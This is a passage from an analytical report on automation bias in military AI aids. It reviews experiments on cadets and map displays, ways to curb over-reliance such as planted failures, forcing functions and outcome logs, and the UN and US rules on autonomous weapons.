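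The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' performance, though it acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Its results give the suggestion little support. The cadets scored higher than the civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 versus 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but neither a person's score nor their opinions about AI predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

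That could be because the relationship is curved. In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn had found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. If over-reliance rises with the first bit of knowledge and then falls, a test for a steady rise or fall can miss it. The cadets' advantage would then come from being past the peak. But it could also have causes unrelated to AI, such as the cadets being more careful or more used to making decisions quickly. Testing the training itself would require randomly assigning similar cadets to receive it earlier or later.

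More of the cadets than of the civilians found AI exciting and expected it to have many benefits, but the cadets were also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. As in several of the aviation studies, these opinions predicted behaviour poorly.

### A sentence about testing in place of a probability

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Matched civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, respectively. Kahn and colleagues see this contrast as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

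Both kinds of adviser in this experiment were equally likely to be right, so the cadets' preference for the well-tested one could not have made them more accurate. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is still sensible, and the preference shows that the cadets responded to evidence of testing. It does not show that their trust matched the aid's reliability. The full sample of 9,000 civilians also switched more when the adviser was well tested, so this response does not require an officer's education.

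The sentence about testing also differs from a confidence score such as "80% hostile" because it describes the adviser's history rather than one aircraft. A useful score would have been lower in the harder rounds, where a feature was hidden, and higher where all three were clear. The sentence varied at random, so participants could not use it to tell which identifications were doubtful. The experiment therefore cannot show whether cadets would respond well to a calibrated score, or whether they would discount a high one when the aircraft looked wrong.

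Participants in both groups had to look at the aircraft and commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably reduced over-reliance. The aircraft task therefore measures what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. It largely excludes the weak form, in which people never look at the evidence, as often happened in Lyell's prescribing studies.

The task also gave participants little chance to become complacent. Each received advice at most ten times, from advisers whose descriptions kept changing, and never had the long run of successes that leads an operator to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite the finding that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Officers who use a dependable system for a year could do much worse than the cadets, who took a median of 12 minutes to complete the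 survey.

The experiment did not test for omission errors. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so there was nothing for them to miss. An officer who watches a map for hours, waiting for the software to mark a launcher, faces a different task. Skitka's instructions to students reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so the cadets' low rate of commission errors may not extend to omissions.

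### Is this the first military evidence?

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". This is too strong as a broad claim, because the live-fire experiment had already studied a very similar question. It gave soldiers an identification aid that was wrong 40% of the time and examined how the aid's reliability affected their decisions to engage.

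The West Point study recorded people's judgments before and after AI advice and compared a military group with civilians on the same task. The live-fire experiment had no civilian group, and its aid was a transponder system, not an algorithm that recognises aircraft. But the West Point participants were students who had not yet commanded anyone. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The researchers recommend repeating the test with experienced officers, sergeants and members of other services.

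In earlier work, some of it with Robert Sparrow, Paul Lushenko surveyed American cadets and officers about military AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in principle but are conservative about how it should be used and supervised. Lushenko's 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions of options whose features vary. This method can show which features of a system make officers more willing to accept it, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

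### Probabilities on a commander's map

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested a display that gave actual probabilities. The experiment used aided target recognition, software that suggests what a detected object is, and showed the results on a shared tactical map. Participants followed a simulated battle that paused at decision points so that the researchers could test how well they understood the situation. In one design, a label beside each symbol gave the probability that the identification was right. In the other, users had to hover over a dot on the symbol to see the details.

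The labels gave users the best understanding of the situation and ensured that everyone read the relevant probabilities. The time needed to look up each probability without labels may explain much of this. If pointing at a symbol and reading its number takes two seconds, checking a map with 30 symbols takes a minute, which is as long as the Patriot crew had to decide. A user in a hurry will point at a few and treat the rest as certain. Labels remove the need to point, though on a crowded map they may cover each other or the terrain.

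Users need to understand the display to have calibrated trust in it, but understanding alone is not enough. A user who correctly reports that the map rates a vehicle "90% hostile" has understood the map, even if the true rate is 60% and the user is about to call for a strike without looking at the image. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have had to include cases where the aid gave a high probability to a wrong answer and record whether users caught the errors. The sample was also small, and the researchers tested only two designs.

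The next table sets out what each experiment showed its participants about the certainty of an identification.

| Task | What participants learned about certainty | What the experiment measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting with an aid on the rifle | Some learned the aid's overall reliability | Trust, sensitivity and response bias | Bryant |
| The same task with new displays | A graphic of the aid's reliability | Sensitivity and reliance | Bryant |
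| Shooting with a map of friendly positions | Some learned of a ten-second delay | Performance with and without aids | Bryant and Smith |
| Classifying aircraft | A sentence on how far the adviser had been tested | Changes of answer after advice | Kahn and colleagues |
| Following a battle on a map | A probability for each identification | Understanding of the situation | *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* |

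The map experiment displayed probabilities for individual targets but did not measure over-reliance, which the aircraft experiment measured without displaying probabilities. Researchers could combine the two fairly easily by keeping the aircraft task, giving half the participants a calibrated score with each identification, and planting a few wrong identifications with high scores. This would show whether people check more when the score is low and whether a high score stops them from looking for themselves. Half of each group should see the advice before answering, as operators usually do.

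Planning is much harder to study in this way. None of the experiments in the table involved a plan, and the evidence from the brigade at Fort Polk and the War College has no comparison group. A fair test would give many staffs the same flawed plan, tell half of them that a language model wrote it and the other half that an officer did, and record which staffs found the flaw. If 40% of staffs kept the plan when told an officer wrote it and 60% kept it when told a language model did, researchers would need about 97 staffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five officers to a staff, the test would occupy 970 officers for hours and produce one result per staff, whereas the aircraft survey got ten answers from each cadet in about 12 minutes.

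## Measures against over-reliance and what they achieve

Any measure that makes people follow an aid less often will reduce commission errors, even if they reject advice at random. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. Someone who follows them all makes five commission errors. If a general warning leads that person to reject one in five at random, they will on average make four commission errors but also reject 19 good recommendations.

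| Response to 100 recommendations, 95 of them right | Commission errors | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Follow them all | 5 | 0 |
| Reject one in five at random | 4 | 19 |
| Reject half at random | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Use a check that exposes 80% of wrong advice and wrongly discredits 2% of right advice | 1 | 1.9 |

Skitka's students followed fewer false directives after she had explained commission errors to them. If only those errors are counted, the warning produced a 20% improvement. That result doesn't show whether the students got better at spotting false directives or just became less willing to follow any. To find out, researchers also have to count how often people reject correct advice.

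### Training with failures and base rates

Simulator drills can teach pilots to take every fire message as true. Instructors could counter this by sometimes giving a false message while leaving the other engine readings normal. Pilots would then practise reading the gauges when they are tempted to rely on the message alone.

Research on how trust changes gives this idea some indirect support. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues report that people react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes, and that their trust in a system of constant reliability changes less as they gain experience. A failure early in training should therefore have more effect than one after a year of successes. Marusich and colleagues also cite a study in which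 people who over-relied on an aid in one block of trials tended to do so in the next, so instructors could use planted failures to find those who need more practice.

Planting false messages in drills may teach trainees the wrong failure rate. If one drill in five contains a false message, but only one in 200 of the real aid's messages is false, trainees who judge by the drills will overestimate its error rate by a factor of 40. They will then avoid commission errors partly by rejecting good advice. Instructors can limit this by stating the real rate and by grading trainees on whether they read the gauges, including in drills where the message was true. Planted failures could do harm with ACAS X, because pilots who have learned to doubt its instructions may respond too late.

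A 1991 US Navy manual shows how time pressure can undo training in scepticism. As Kahn and colleagues describe, it warned AEGIS crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

People also need new training when the aid changes. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to less capable ones. They also describe how Boeing added new flight control software to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. In two crashes and a near-crash, pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and the crashes killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. A unit could apply this by retesting its operators after each major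 update, though it would have to take them off duty to do so.

Operators also need practice without the aid, because a person who can't identify a track unaided has no independent judgement to check the aid's score against. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft. The crash raised concern that automation had left pilots too few chances to practise flying in difficult conditions.

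Teaching base rates instead addresses how people interpret the score. In the British Post Office scandal, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, after ordinary accounting software showed money missing. Anyone trained to ask how common such theft had been before would have had a strong reason to suspect the software.

Teaching officers to correct for the base rate may not be enough, since the experienced air traffic operators in the 2013 study understood that forecasts were uncertain but could not use that knowledge in their decisions. Officers who have learned the correction may also apply it to scores that engineers have already adjusted. Showing the base rate behind the score on the display would prevent this double correction more reliably than another hour of lessons.

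### Judging before the advice appears

"Cognitive forcing functions" are measures that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and make people analyse the evidence. Marusich and colleagues list three kinds used with AI: asking for a decision before showing the advice, delaying the advice, and showing it only on request. They cite experiments in which such measures reduced over-reliance. In one study of visual search, people missed fewer targets when a computer's markings appeared only after they had searched the image themselves.

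How much this helps depends on what people do when they disagree with the aid. Suppose a person identifies 77% of aircraft correctly, as the West Point cadets did in practice, and the aid is right 94% of the time. If the person's errors are independent of the aid's and the only answers are "friendly" and "hostile", the two will disagree in about 26 cases out of 100. The aid will be right in about 22 of these and the person in fewer than five.

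Someone who always keeps their first answer will follow no wrong advice that contradicts it, but will also reject all 22 correct recommendations that contradict it, so they get no benefit from the aid. Someone who investigates each disagreement has a chance to catch 77% of the aid's errors by examining about a quarter of the cases. A first judgement is therefore most useful for showing which cases need a closer look, though it can't reveal the one or two cases in 100 where the person and the aid make the same mistake.

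This method takes time, and a hurried officer may write down a token answer just to see the advice. It also requires hiding the score at first, which conflicts with the finding that probability labels beside every symbol gave map users the best understanding of a battle. A headquarters could leave the labels on for general monitoring and hide them from one analyst who reviews proposed strikes. The benefit may also vary by person. In work that Marusich and colleagues cite, people who enjoy demanding thought gained more from forcing functions than people who don't.

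### Cues for misplaced trust

A continuous confidence display helped pilots deal with icing, but it takes up space and attention even when trust is already appropriate. The alternative is a cue that appears only when the user seems to trust the aid too much or too little. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a company presentation about software for air combat, gives conditions for such a cue, which he takes from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. The user over-trusts the aid when

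user's estimate of the aid's reliability > user's own reliability > aid's actual reliability

and under-trusts it when both signs point the other way. Suppose an aid is right 60% of the time, the user alone would be right 75% of the time, and the user believes that the aid is right 90% of the time. The user will wrongly rely on the aid, so the cue appears. If the aid were right 80% of the time, the user would still overrate it but would be correct to rely on it, so no cue would appear.

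Taylor reports that Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue, and that each improved trust calibration compared with no cue. The cues address under-trust as well as over-trust, so they need not reduce commission errors by making people reject good advice. A designer who kept only the warning against over-trust would lose that advantage.

To use the rule in flight, a system has to estimate all three quantities continuously. Taylor's project planned to infer a pilot's trust from heart rate, skin response, eye movements and how often the pilot took control. It also displayed the chance of winning the fight in the next 30 seconds, which was hard to compute. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Another part of the display showed who had the advantage, and some pilots wanted to see it only when they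 were on the defensive.

The aid's actual reliability in the case at hand is the hardest quantity to estimate. A system may overestimate that reliability when the input is unfamiliar, and the cue warning of low reliability will then fail to appear when the user most needs it. Users who have learned to expect a cue may take its absence as reassurance. Skitka's students made this kind of omission error when their aid gave no prompt, so a cue can reduce one kind of error while causing another.

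Frequent reminders to pay attention don't solve over-reliance. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The following April, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered this update. Like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, a reminder to stay alert doesn't show the user which moment is dangerous.

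### A record of scores and outcomes

A staff can test an aid's scores itself by keeping a log. For each case, an officer records the score exactly as it appeared, the software version, the operator's own judgement if they made one before seeing the score, and the action taken. When the outcome becomes known, the officer adds it and notes how it was learned. If the outcome is never learned, the entry stays marked "unknown". Leaving such cases out, or counting them as harmless because nothing happened, would distort the result.

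The officer then groups the cases by score and compares each score with the share of those cases that proved hostile. The figures in this example are invented.

| Score | Cases | Outcomes known | Hostile among the known | Possible share hostile among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 (89%) | 80% to 90% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 32% to 92% |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 3% to 98% |

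The officer fills in the last column by counting all the unknown cases first as harmless, then as hostile. The record for tracks scored 90% gives that score some support. The other two scores look far too low from the known outcomes alone, but so many cases are unknown that both could be accurate. Even with complete records, the staff would need dozens of outcomes at each score to detect a ten-point error.

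A staff's record of confirmed cases can mislead because the staff doesn't choose which cases to investigate at random. Suppose an aid gives each of 100 tracks a 50% chance of being hostile, and 50 of them are, so the score is well calibrated. The staff investigates the tracks that look most threatening and learns the truth about 40 of the hostile ones and 10 of the harmless ones. In its record, 40 of 50 tracks, or 80%, were hostile. A commander who requires at least a 75% chance before acting might use this record to justify acting on every track scored 50%, even though half of them are harmless.

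Random follow-up corrects this. In the example, the staff would also investigate 10 randomly chosen tracks from the 50 it would otherwise have ignored. On average, two of these would be hostile. Each checked track represents five ignored ones, so the two count as ten. Adding the 40 hostile tracks already found gives 50 out of 100, the correct figure. With such a small sample, the estimate could easily be off by five or ten percentage points, and each extra check takes a drone flight or an analyst's time.

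The source of each outcome matters too. An analyst who "confirms" a launcher by looking at the same image the software used has not added an independent outcome. If an aircraft turns away after a warning, we can't observe what it would have done without the warning.

Feedback about outcomes seems more promising than feedback about users' own trust, which did not improve reliance in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*. Parmar's students improved after a phase with outcome feedback, although easier cases may explain part of the improvement. A staff with a full log can see where it has overruled sound advice as well as where it has followed bad advice. If an incident file held only the aid's mistakes, people would learn from it to trust the aid less, however accurate the aid was.

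### Specialists in the unit

Someone has to keep a record of the model's performance and know how to interpret it. A specialist could ask the developers where and when they collected their data, compare that with local conditions, and warn the commander when an update makes the old record obsolete. The specialist could also explain how the model performed on similar cases and which conditions made it fail, but not why the model gave a particular score.

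One argument for such a post is that a specialist would be independent and, unlike the second student in Skitka's pairs, would bring information that isn't on the screen. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about decisions to use military force, argues for education in AI, people who challenge the group's assumptions, and institutional checks such as audit trails. The Navy spreads some of this checking across the crew by having several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode.

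A headquarters that works around the clock would need at least three specialists to keep one always on duty. Their presence could also encourage the rest of the staff to stop checking. A commander who hears only that "the AI officer is happy with it" has to trust someone's conclusion without seeing the evidence, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did. To avoid this, the specialist should state the weakest condition behind a score, for example that the developers had no data from this region, and leave the decision to the people responsible for it.

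### Retrieving facts instead of predicting

Another proposal would avoid probabilities altogether. Price, Murray and colleagues (2026) at the US Army War College describe what they call "axiomatic AI" in War Room, the college's online journal. The system would retrieve facts from approved sources and use formal logic to draw conclusions from them. The sources include doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and the unit's shared maps of friendly and enemy forces. Staffs would use the results in planning documents and in their running estimates, the assessments that each section continually updates.

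Price and colleagues propose that systems link each statement to a source, because the language models they examined invented facts, mixed official doctrine with commentary, and gave confident but wrong descriptions of Army processes. An officer could then look up the source. The links would also show when several reports come from the same drone.

What the system could settle depends on the question.

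| Staff question | What approved sources can supply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the northern bridge carry our vehicles? | The bridge's load limit and the vehicles' weight | Damage since the last survey |
| How much fuel does the battalion have? | The latest recorded amount | Fuel used or lost since then |
| What does doctrine prescribe for a river crossing? | The relevant passage | Whether it suits this river and this enemy |
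| Where are the enemy's launchers? | Reports, with their dates and origins | False reports, and launchers nobody has seen |
| What will the enemy do if we cross at dawn? | Enemy doctrine and past behaviour | The enemy's intentions |

Formal logic guarantees a conclusion only if the facts it starts from are true. If a conclusion depends on ten records, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The map of enemy forces is a particularly weak starting point, because officers may already have turned uncertain detections into symbols that don't show the uncertainty. A system that retrieves a launcher symbol will report accurately what is on the map, but the launcher itself may not be there.

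Removing the percentages would not eliminate automation bias, because Skitka's students and the professional pilots followed definite statements that their own gauges contradicted. A staff officer may check an answer labelled "verified" even less than a draft from a language model. The system would help most with the parts of a plan that have right answers, such as loads, distances and fuel, provided it also shows the age and origin of each record.

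War Room's article reports no test of the concept. Price and colleagues consider it technically feasible because Onebrief, a planning software company that already works within the Army's data environment, is willing to take part. That gives them a way to try the idea but is not evidence that it works. The Army program they hope to join currently concentrates on targeting, and layers of permissions separate the databases the system would need to read.

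### What the rules require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems by an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States should, under the draft, take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and train operators in what the systems can and cannot do. The draft contains no test of whether a state has done enough, so a state could satisfy it with a training course that does not change operators' behaviour.

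Later drafts kept many of these ideas. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praises the July 2026 version for its detailed measures on human judgement and control, and for requiring tests in realistic and variable conditions. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias, but did not specify which kind of bias. It also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control".

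In the final week, delegates weakened or clarified some of the wording, depending on one's view. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair said that because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system, the new text would ensure only that it can be understood. A system could meet that wording even if its operator had never read the manual. By the last evening, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye was referring to "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Türkiye also said it understood these words to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control.

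The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. When the chair presented it a week later, he listed measures on human judgement, risk and accountability but did not single out automation bias (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report is not a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November the convention's review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

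These texts also cover only some of the aids discussed here. The December draft concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The chair explained in September that coverage depends on what a system can do, so a battery with an automatic mode might be covered even while its crew fires by hand. A language model that drafts a plan, or a database that ranks suspects for an officer to review, would not be covered.

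The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and their interfaces must be easy for trained operators to understand. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has a wider scope but is not binding. It calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias.

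In civil aviation, the European Union's safety agency, EASA, issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. One of its objectives for designers is that a system should be able to indicate how reliable its output is. The FAA's roadmap of the same year distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. A system that keeps learning can change while a staff is still recording the scores and outcomes needed to test it.
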